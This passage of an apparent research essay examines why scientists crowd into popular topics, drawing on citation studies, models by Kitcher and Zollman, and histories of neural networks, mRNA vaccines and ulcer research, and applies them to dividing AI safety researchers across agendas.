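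The size of a field may not be the reason its famous papers stay on top. Large fields also tend to be old, and Chu and Evans suggest that a young field may try various directions until it finds a productive one, then settle on it and grow as a result. If so, the famous papers stay on top because they were right. Size still had an effect after Chu and Evans accounted for time, and even veteran researchers cited the famous papers more in years when their field published more. The second finding fits the idea of overloaded readers quite well, but Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

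A fixed list of famous papers also may not mean that a field is stagnant. The most cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans agree that the field has kept advancing. Biologists cite the paper because they use its method for measuring small amounts of protein, which doesn't stop anyone from having new ideas. The problem with disruption scores is that they depend on citation habits. The more references a paper lists, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score.

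Evans worked on this study, both studies of chemical research, and the main study of AI tools in science. The findings agree, but they come from overlapping teams with similar methods, so they are weaker evidence than the same findings from separate groups would be.

### Outsiders and newcomers

A few leading scientists can shape what a field works on, but it is hard to tell whether they hold others back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) investigated this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at what happened to the subfields of eminent life scientists who died early. Scientists usually leave a topic because of how the research is going, but an early death seldom has anything to do with that, so any later changes in the subfield are more likely to be effects of the scientist's absence.

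In the working-paper version, which covered 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues found that the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield after the star's death. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. These additional papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited, and often came from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before. Outsiders entered only subfields that were less resistant to ideas from elsewhere. Intellectual, social and financial barriers kept them out of others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long".

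This is better evidence of cause than the citation patterns in large fields, but it covers a narrower question. It shows that prominent people affect who works on a topic, and that some of the people they deter do good work. It doesn't show that science gained overall, because the newcomers would presumably have worked on something else if the star had lived, and nobody has measured the loss to their old subjects.

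Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. This "pivot penalty" also appeared among scientists who switched to COVID-19, according to the study, which *Nature* published in 2025. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent review of the working paper, the evaluator praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of switching. The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

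If the penalty reflects a real lack of expertise, a rush into a popular topic produces less than you'd expect from the number of researchers involved, because many of them aren't very good at the work yet. Lacking expertise elsewhere would also explain why researchers stay with a topic after the best problems are gone. But a switch that reduces a researcher's citations can still be good for everyone else. An expert on another virus who turned to COVID-19 in 2020 may have written a less influential paper than usual on a much more urgent problem.

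### AI research and AI tools

AI researchers crowded into deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and it took over the field around 2014. Other approaches faded quickly, including support vector machines (a method of separating data into classes) and Bayesian networks (diagrams for reasoning about probabilities). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a 2024 argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks, standard tests that give each system a score, were partly responsible. Researchers can reliably raise a deep learning system's score by making it bigger, but this often doesn't work for other methods. If researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, Koch and Peterson wrote, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

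This account of how a field narrows is plausible, and SAE researchers did something similar when they competed on reconstruction scores. It is a much less convincing example of distortion, because deep learning went on to produce the most capable AI systems ever built. Researchers who moved to it in 2014 were right about where progress would come from. Koch and Peterson's complaint is stronger if progress means something besides accuracy. Systems that were easier to understand might have been worth having even if they scored lower, but a benchmark that measures only accuracy gives researchers no reason to build them.

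AI also affects topic choice in other sciences, because scientists use it as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

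Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. These differences may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists take up new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, though such a comparison can't account for everything that affects a scientist's success.

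The researchers measured the range of topics by using a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects sit close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller subfields.

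Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction in the range of topics scientists study, but they compare two groups of papers. The total range shrinks only if scientists leave other topics to write AI papers, not if they write them in addition to the work they would have done anyway. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total over the whole period, so the effect on science so far is probably small, though that could change as more scientists use AI.

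To explain the narrower range, they tested whether scientists had applied AI to topics that were already popular, influential or favoured by funders, and found almost no relationship with any of these. Instead, scientists used AI where they had plenty of data. So a field can become more concentrated without anybody following a fashion, because a new tool works much better on some topics than on others.

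### What carries over to AI safety

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that researchers go where the tools and data are. Studies of genes and of AI tools both support it, using different methods, and it fits the popularity of free SAEs and automated metrics in AI safety. Safety researchers also make the kind of choice that Richardson and colleagues found in genetics. An SAE turns up far more active features than anyone can describe, so a researcher has to choose which to write about, and those with familiar labels are the easiest to explain.

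Caution in choosing topics is less of a worry in a young field. In Rzhetsky and colleagues' simulations, staying close to a few important subjects was an efficient way to begin. AI safety in its current form is under fifteen years old and has perhaps a few thousand people, even counting policy staff and the company teams that work on RLHF. But an agenda can mature faster than the field as a whole. Mechanistic interpretability has grown so quickly that its researchers may already need to explore less central topics, while someone who joins a small agenda such as control can still find plenty of work on its central questions.

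AI safety is also small by Chu and Evans's standards. It had 3,813 arXiv papers in 2025, and on their fitted curve a bit more than a third of the papers in a field that size would disrupt earlier work more than they develop it. The comparison is loose, because they counted published papers in established subjects and many AI safety papers are preprints. The list of famous work is probably still changing, too, given how quickly the active agendas have turned over. A more immediate problem is that keeping up with the 2025 papers would have meant reading ten a day, and researchers who can't do that will rely on shortcuts such as a well-known laboratory's name.

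Prominent people probably matter more in AI safety than in the life sciences, because there are fewer of them and they control more of the entry routes, such as places at MATS. The effect of a leader's departure may not carry over to AI safety. The conference data show no rush of outsiders into agent foundations after MIRI moved away from it, although one case over such a short time is weak evidence. Outsiders need a reason to enter as well as an opening, and agent foundations offered them few jobs and no easy first projects.

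The pivot penalty may be lower in AI safety, at least for now. Many people in the field are new to research and have little past work to depart from, and someone who moves from interpretability to control still uses most of the same skills. That would make it easier to correct a poor distribution of researchers than in biology, where changing subjects can mean new equipment and years of training. Moving from machine learning to agent foundations is harder, because the mathematics is different and few people are available to teach it.

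Biologists have a list of human genes, so they can identify genes that nobody has studied. There is no similar list of the problems that must be solved to make advanced AI safe, so counting papers can show which known agendas are small but can't reveal one that no one has thought of. Researchers also can't score agendas the way Rzhetsky and colleagues scored strategies, because there is no finished network to compare them with. Most of the other studies judge value by citations, but citations are themselves a form of attention, so they are a poor way to tell whether attention has gone to the wrong place.

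Publishing failures should help in AI safety for the same reason it helped in the simulations. DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, for instance, could save other groups from repeating the same tests. Studies of other sciences give less guidance on how fast AI safety, which is already expanding, should grow. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that the best way to grow a new field remains unclear.

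Delay may also do more harm in AI safety than in biology. Biologists can still study a neglected gene in thirty years, and many scientific papers, known as "sleeping beauties", went almost unnoticed for decades before others saw their value. If very capable AI systems arrive within a few years, a neglected safety method that researchers rediscover in 2050 will have come too late. A short deadline makes it more harmful to ignore good ideas, but it also leaves less time to explore doubtful ones. Rzhetsky and colleagues counted how many experiments each strategy needed and set no deadline, so their results don't show how a field that is short of time should divide its people between popular and neglected topics.

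## When is it right to follow the crowd?

The large studies of biology and chemistry show that scientists crowd into familiar topics, but they can rarely show which other division of effort would have been better. Philosophers and economists have studied that question with simplified models, where they can calculate the best division of researchers and compare it with the one that results when everyone chooses freely. In these models, crowding can be right if an agenda needs many people before it produces anything, or if time is short. It does harm when researchers share a false belief about the alternatives or copy each other's choices without adding new evidence.

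### How competition can spread researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival theories or methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use them. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have had a better chance if some of them had built models.

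In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has the same chance of getting the prize, so each chemist's chance of winning is the chance that their method works divided by the number of chemists using it. As more chemists take up X-rays, each one's chance shrinks, until a selfish chemist does better by switching to models. Chemists who want fame can therefore divide the work better than chemists who want only the truth.

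The story also shows why believing in an approach and working on it are separate decisions. A chemist may think model-building will probably fail and still be right to try it, because so many others are already using X-rays. Kitcher points out that this makes sense only if the chemist takes other people's choices into account.

Science's priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was days behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the rule divides resources especially well when a second success brings society little extra benefit. Chemists need to find the structure of a molecule only once, for example. The rule suits AI safety less well, because a second safeguard that works in a different way is valuable when the first may fail, and the rule would give its inventor too little credit.

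### A worked example

Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between two agendas, A and B, and that success on either would make AI safe enough. Whether one succeeds has no bearing on the other. With n people working on them, their chances of success are:

A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The 0.6 and 0.3 are the agendas' maximum chances of success. Even with unlimited staff, A has a 40% chance of failing because the idea behind it may be wrong. The part in brackets is the fraction of the maximum chance that n people can reach. Twenty people reach 63% of it and 60 reach 95%, so each new person adds less than the one before. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

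| How people choose | On A | On B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising agenda | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner picks the best split | 63 | 37 | 68% |
| Everyone picks the better chance per head | 72 | 28 | 68% |
| Per head, but people think B's ceiling is 0.15 | 93 | 7 | 63% |
| Per head, but people think B's ceiling is 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 60% |

The planner moves 37 people from A to B because this lowers A's chance of success by only two percentage points while raising B's from zero to 25%. When researchers choose selfishly, slightly too many work on A, but the loss is less than half a percentage point.

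Now suppose hype about A convinces everyone that B's ceiling is 0.05. The first person to join B would expect a 0.24% chance of success, while their share of A's chance would be 0.6%, so nobody joins. The same happens whenever people put B's ceiling below about 0.12. With nobody working on it, B produces no results that could correct the mistake.

The false belief causes most of the harm, since selfish researchers with accurate beliefs did almost as well as the planner. But selfishness makes that harm worse. A planner who shared the false belief that B's ceiling was 0.05 would still send about 16 people there, because those people would add almost nothing to A. The true chance of success would then be 66%.

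In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined how the priority rule might fail and leave one research programme with far more people than it should have. He notes that even when a braking effect dampens a bias towards one programme, some herding remains. In the fourth row of the table, for example, people who underrate B by half still send it seven researchers because A is so crowded, but they would have sent 28 if their beliefs were accurate.

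### When an agenda needs a critical mass

The example assumes that the first people to join an agenda add the most. In some fields they add very little, because they first have to build tools, agree on problems and train others. Kitcher's second curve describes this case. If an agenda needs K people to reach its ceiling, then n people get this much of the way:

3(n/K)² − 2(n/K)³

Progress is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again near the ceiling. If A and B keep the same ceilings but each needs all 100 researchers, ten researchers get only 3% of the way. The split of 63 to 37 now has a 47% chance of success, while putting everyone on A has a 60% chance. In this case, following the crowd is right even for someone who cares only about the outcome.

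Even when an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, concentrating on one isn't always best, because the field may be big enough to staff both. If each needs only 30 people, the best plan is to give both at least 30, for a 72% chance of success. But selfish researchers may never reach this split. If everyone starts on A, one person who leaves for B has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding alone, compared with a 0.6% share of A's chance if they stay, so nobody leaves.

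Kitcher's remedy is for people to move in groups. A laboratory director who changes direction takes the graduate students along, and Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make science more flexible. With these numbers, if about eight people moved to B together, none would do better by going back to A. Others would then benefit from joining them, until the split settled near 67 to 33 and the chance of success reached 72%.

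This complicates the common advice to work on something neglected. One more person adds the most to a neglected agenda under the first curve, but under the second they may add almost nothing unless others follow.

### When people copy choices without adding evidence

Kitcher's selfish chemists avoid crowds, but people often treat a crowd as a sign that a topic is good. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published economic models of how this can go wrong even if everyone is rational. The result is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy earlier choices and so stop adding evidence of their own.

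Suppose newcomers choose one after another between two research agendas, A and B. One is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be. Each newcomer studies the evidence privately and gets the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

The first person follows her own evidence. The second does the same if his evidence agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If both chose A, the third person should choose A too, even if her own evidence favours B, since the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

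With these numbers, the crowd ends up on the worse agenda about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the 30% for one person deciding alone. Even in a crowd of 100, the choice may reflect the evidence of only the first two people. If all 100 had pooled their evidence instead, they would almost never have been wrong.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a test result that favours B and is no more reliable than one person's private evidence. The next newcomer whose own evidence favours B should choose B, even if 100 people have already chosen A.

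In AI safety, newcomers can easily see which topics others work on, but it takes much longer to find out why. One complaint is that junior researchers took up AI control without knowing Redwood Research's reasons for it, which is how a cascade could start. Those reasons may have been good, but people who joined without knowing them provided no further evidence for them. The number of people who examined the question for themselves is therefore a better guide to whether to join a crowd than the crowd's total size.

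### When a community gives up too soon

People can settle on the wrong option even when they share their evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a model that two economists had devised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the basic problem in this model as the trade-off between exploiting ideas that a field already has and exploring for better ones.

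Imagine a group of doctors with two drugs. The old one works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, and the process repeats.

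Zollman modelled doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one, and found that well-connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. The doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is using it. If they all share their results, one unlucky run can persuade everyone to go back to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would show their mistake. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the unlucky results reach a few doctors while the rest keep trying the new drug.

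This suggests that researchers might do better if they knew less about each other's work, but the effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results from running the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as the group or the number of patients grew. The paper concludes that poor communication helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good.

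The ring also takes much longer. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

AI safety might fall within this narrow range, since it is a small field and it is hard to tell which agendas are better. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities the model fits. They also cite two experiments with some evidence of a similar effect. In one, people searching for high payoffs seemed to do better in less connected groups when the search was hard. O'Connor argues in *Modelling Scientific Communities* (2023) that most models of this kind work best when combined with evidence from real science.

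Keeping researchers from seeing each other's results would be a poor remedy even if the effect were large. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some people keep testing an option that looks worse, and to require more data before dropping it. Both practices keep a field from giving up too soon while still letting everyone see all the results. Interpretability researchers could have benefited from them when they turned from neurons to SAEs, since the evidence that revived interest in neurons came from the few people who went back and tested them.

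Jingyi Wu found that how people copy also matters. If everyone switches to the best solution they can see, the group may get stuck on a mediocre one. If they accept any solution better than their own, the group keeps a variety of approaches for longer and can survey more of them before it settles, as long as people don't copy each other too often.

### Do fields need rebels?

A well-known argument for supporting unfashionable researchers comes from a simulation in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009). The simulation represents a research topic as a map of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach to the topic, and its height is the importance of what scientists would learn by trying it. The map is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat ground and can see only nearby squares.

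"Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. Ten mavericks nearly always found both peaks, in 80 turns on average, while 200 followers found both only 12% of the time. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable squares that the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and recommended having a few mavericks among many followers because mavericks probably cost more to support.

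The followers were stuck because of a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that followers moved to visited squares that were as good as their own, when they should have moved only to better ones. A follower on flat ground would take one step, move back to the square it had just left, and repeat this forever. Another error made the scientists in the comparison group, who ignored everyone else, stand still on 98% of their turns.

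When Alexander and colleagues corrected how the followers were modeled, mavericks no longer helped them. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on its own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined. The mixed group explored more in total only because of the squares the mavericks found themselves.

They also tested a group in which everyone followed the same rule of steering away from anyone who came too close. A hundred of these scientists typically found both peaks in 37 turns, compared with 54 for mavericks. A field can therefore spread out without two kinds of people if everyone pays attention to where the others are.

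Alexander and colleagues concluded only that this simulation fails to show the value of variety, not that variety is useless. They also tried more complicated maps, on which the value of one choice depends on many others. Copying other people's improvements sped up progress when similar approaches had similar value, often by a factor of two or more. It made no difference when their values were unrelated, because a change that helped one scientist could easily hurt another. Scientists rarely know which kind of map they are on. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extended the original simulation and found that variety and learning from others help only on sufficiently difficult problems, much as Rosenstock and colleagues found for poor communication.

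### When crowding makes sense in AI safety

Shared tools are a good reason to join a popular safety agenda. Weisberg and Muldoon point out that followers can presumably borrow techniques, equipment and background research, while mavericks have to do more for themselves. Someone who joins mechanistic interpretability will therefore probably produce useful work sooner than someone starting an agenda alone.

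But an agenda needs to build its tools only once, and with 100 to 200 people working full-time on reverse engineering, interpretability probably already has a critical mass. The critical-mass argument matters more for the smallest agendas, such as the learning-theoretic one, where Arb Research counted three people. One more person might help a great deal or achieve almost nothing, depending on which of Kitcher's curves applies, and nobody has measured the curve for any safety agenda. The critical mass may be small in some cases, since somewhere between 5 and 50 full-time researchers were enough to produce a steady flow of work on control.

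A short deadline also favours concentration. Suppose that progress depends on the total number of years that people put in, so that halving the time has the same effect as halving the staff. The best split in the first worked example then changes like this:

| Time available | Best split between A and B | Chance of success | Chance with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 63 to 37 | 68% | 60% |
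| Half | 75 to 25 | 58% | 55% |
| A quarter | 100 to 0 | 43% | 43% |

When time is short, even the last person to join agenda A adds a lot, so there is nobody to spare for agenda B. As a field grows, each extra person on A adds less. The number of people working full-time on technical safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is a reason to spread them across more agendas unless the time left has shrunk just as fast.

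Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about urgency by a different route. He considered two rival theories, one of which is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being the true one. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, and putting everyone on the false one loses the same amount. Dividing people between them is worth a smaller amount, u₂, if it settles which theory is true, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that a fully staffed true theory overcomes its problems, dividing people is better when:

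p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose that p is 0.8. If the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the field should divide its people unless immediate success is worth more than eight times as much as settling the question. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, it should divide them unless immediate success is worth more than one and a third times as much. So urgency justifies concentrating on a clear favourite, but it has to be extreme to justify concentrating on a slight one.

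Feedback from real models makes crowding safer, because a bad idea is less likely to survive for long. When experiments give clear answers, Zollman's effect disappears and a published result can break a cascade. SAE researchers had this feedback, and DeepMind's tests exposed weaknesses in the method within a year and a half. Researchers get little such feedback on agendas for controlling AI systems far more capable than people, so a mistaken consensus about those agendas could last much longer. But today's models may be poor guides to later ones, so researchers who crowd into the agendas with the best feedback could become very confident in findings that don't hold for later models.

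### When it makes sense to spread out

Spreading people out protects a field only if the agendas are unlikely to fail together. The first worked example assumes that A and B are independent. Changing that assumption, while keeping the same ceilings and the same 100 people, has a large effect:

| How the agendas are related | Best split between A and B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| B can work only if A can | 100 to 0 | 60% |
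| Independent | 63 to 37 | 68% |
| A and B can never both work | 57 to 43 | 83% |

Kitcher made the third assumption to simplify his algebra, and it favours spreading researchers across agendas more than the others do. RLHF and control come fairly close to it, because control is meant for when RLHF has failed. Studying SAEs and studying neurons are closer to the first row, because both will fail if people can't understand a model by breaking its activity into parts. A field with twenty agendas may therefore have far fewer than twenty independent chances of success.

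The examples also assume that one success is enough, but safety might require several. Interpretability research might reveal that a model is deceiving people without showing how to stop it. If A and B must both succeed, putting everyone on A guarantees failure. The best split is then 50 to 50, with only a 15% chance of success.

Uncertainty about which agenda is better is another reason to spread out. If A and B had the same ceiling, the best split would be even. People in AI safety disagree strongly about which agendas are promising, and anyone who takes that disagreement seriously should see a smaller gap between the favourites and the rest.

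AI safety probably lacks the kind of reward that would make competition for credit spread researchers across agendas. In Kitcher's model, people share a prize that they receive only if their agenda succeeds. Nobody will know for years which safety agendas succeeded, so employers and funders reward papers instead. A good paper on a popular agenda can get its author a job even if the agenda later fails. Wentworth describes the same kind of reward in arguing that newcomers with quick results stay in the field. Under such rewards, crowding discourages people only when publishable problems, jobs or training places run short.

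Applications to MATS suggest that even a shortage of places does little to deter people from applying to a popular field. For summer 2026, mentors ranked a smaller share of applicants to interpretability than to control and oversight. If applicants cared only about getting in and knew the odds, some would have switched to control and oversight until the rates were about equal. The gap is only rough evidence, because many people applied to both and some mentors may be pickier than others. It may also reflect enthusiasm for interpretability, which is a sensible reason to accept worse odds but doesn't relieve shortages of researchers in other areas.

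## What can be learned from neglected fields that were later vindicated?

A field that nearly everyone has given up on can still recover. People who defend unpopular research often cite neural networks, messenger RNA vaccines and the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. The popular accounts of all three are partly wrong, and the corrected accounts are less encouraging. In each case, an observer might have justified a small bet on the neglected idea but would have had little reason to be confident in it.

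### Neural networks

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Navy. According to the popular story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ended this line of research in 1969 with their book *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple networks could not do certain tasks. Minsky encouraged this story, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those".

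Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was in trouble years before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to other uses of its techniques, such as adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to robotics after its funding for neural networks ran out in 1966. Of the three main American groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons in 1969.

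The technical problem was real, and researchers already knew about it. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is on. The threshold can't be below zero, because the perceptron must stay off when both inputs are off. Each weight must be above the threshold, so their sum must be too, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output solves this, but neural network researchers had no reliable way to train more than one layer. A review article used this example in 1961, and a year later Rosenblatt listed training larger networks among fifteen unsolved problems.

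Minsky and Papert's proofs in *Perceptrons* covered networks with one trainable layer. For larger networks they offered only an intuitive judgement that the approach would fail, as Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out in a 1970 review. Most readers still took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. By then, symbolic AI controlled most of the field's money and authority. Olazaran was likely to find a social explanation, since his thesis starts from the view that technical superiority never settles a scientific controversy. But he is right that the proofs alone didn't justify the broader conclusion. Papert came to dislike the popular story, and in *One AI or Many?* he called it a romantic tale in which he had been given a role.

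Rosenblatt's money came mainly from the Office of Naval Research. One of its former officials remembered giving grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never won its support. But the two camps did share a sponsor, since the Navy office also funded Minsky's early work, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

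During the 1970s a small number of researchers kept working on neural networks, many of them in Europe and Japan, and often within psychology or neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton studied vision in Britain, for example, and James Anderson studied memory in the United States. In 1979 they organised a small meeting in California because, as Anderson recalled, people were doing similar work without knowing about each other. Two years later a research group formed in San Diego. It also attracted psychologists from the symbolic tradition who were frustrated that rules worked poorly for common sense and for handling errors. The two volumes the group published in 1986 brought neural networks back into AI.

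Neural networks still took another 25 years to become the leading approach. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the main obstacle was hardware. Training a network takes a huge number of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time, but ordinary processors did them one after another. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games and films, were much better at doing many calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

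Most of the necessary algorithms were decades old by then. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation, the standard way to train many layers, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. If that is right, somebody had worked out the method six years before *Perceptrons* appeared, but Rosenblatt's field didn't know how to use it.

An observer in 1969 could have seen that people's dismissal of neural networks went further than Minsky and Papert's proofs justified. It would have been much harder to foresee that the networks would eventually work, or that their success would depend on chips developed for the video game market. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. He had an obvious reason to defend his old office, but the history of the hardware supports him. More money in 1969 might have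 led researchers to backpropagation sooner, though it probably wouldn't have produced modern AI in the 1970s. Hooker also admits that it is hard to work out how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. In the popular account of how these vaccines were developed, the biochemist Katalin Karikó pursued the idea for decades while the scientific establishment ignored her.

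Katalin Karikó never won a major grant from the National Institutes of Health, according to *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, and was demoted. *The forerunners and successful partnerships behind the BioNTech mRNA vaccine* describes her moving from laboratory to laboratory in search of someone who would pay for her research. In 1997 she met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a photocopier, and they began studying why cells treat foreign mRNA as an infection and react with inflammation. In 2005 they showed that changing uridine, one of mRNA's building blocks, prevented this reaction. The Nobel Assembly (2023) gave them the prize in medicine for this line of work.

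*Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper, and *From rejection to the Nobel Prize* reports that reviewers called it "not novel". Karikó, by contrast, said her grant applications failed because her work was too novel. Weissman said the people who reviewed their grants didn't think mRNA would make a good treatment. A colleague at the University of Pennsylvania told *Times Higher Education* that when he asked Weissman why their results weren't in the top journals, Weissman answered that nobody believed the data.

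But Karikó and Weissman weren't the only scientists who helped develop mRNA technology. Scientists had used tiny bubbles of fat to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells as early as 1978, according to Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA*. Nature's *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) describes how Robert Malone later improved this method with positively charged bubbles developed by Philip Felgner. The fullest account is *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies how to speed up innovation. It adds that Eli Gilboa at Duke University used mRNA against tumours in mice in 1996. Gilboa also had trouble getting funding, and in 2005 the dean of Duke's medical school refused to pay for more of the work. Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, credits the vaccines to this longer history.

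Many of the people who kept mRNA research going weren't trying to make vaccines. Gilboa's cancer research inspired the founders of BioNTech, which was founded in 2008. Derrick Rossi was looking for a safe way to make stem cells when he used modified mRNA to reprogram skin cells, which led him to found Moderna. *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines* says that he had thousands of genetic diseases in mind and that vaccines were not a priority. DARPA began putting public money into mRNA vaccines in 2010, even though most of the industry experts its programme manager consulted were sceptical.

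Private investors were still doubtful in October 2019, when BioNTech raised little more than half of what it had hoped to on the stock market. A few months later, the COVID-19 pandemic made speed extremely valuable. Manufacturers can make mRNA in hours, while growing a weakened virus takes months. The US government set aside $18 billion for several kinds of vaccine and paid companies to start manufacturing before they had finished their trials. At first, many experts thought Oxford University's vaccine, which used a harmless virus to deliver DNA, was more promising than the mRNA vaccines.

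The Institute for Progress concludes that mRNA vaccines arrived late mainly for lack of money, because researchers solved the remaining problems so quickly once governments paid. That probably overstates how soon the vaccines could have arrived. By 2020 Moderna had greatly improved the fatty coating that gets mRNA into cells, and Karikó and Weissman didn't have that improved coating in 2005. Earlier funding might well have produced a better coating sooner, but the speed of the work in 2020 doesn't show how much sooner.

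An informed observer in 2005 could have noticed that Karikó and Weissman had removed one well-defined obstacle and that several other groups had promising results. The observer would also have known that mRNA falls apart easily and that similar vaccines made from DNA had disappointed. Two years later, a trial of Merck's HIV vaccine, which also used genetic material, failed and may even have made infections more likely. The Institute for Progress itself says that the low opinion of mRNA was arguably reasonable given what people knew. On this evidence, it was sensible both for DARPA to fund a long shot and for most experts to believe it would fail.

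### The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

In the usual story about ulcers, doctors had two theories of the cause, acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American stomach specialist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause most ulcers, but doctors believed him, and research on the bacterial theory stopped for about thirty years. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the spiral bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

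Zollman used this story to illustrate his model of doctors who share an unlucky result and give up on the better drug too soon. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked the story in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* by searching English-language ulcer research from the ten years before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, so Palmer's study can't have been the main reason they did. This removes the best-known historical example of Zollman's model.

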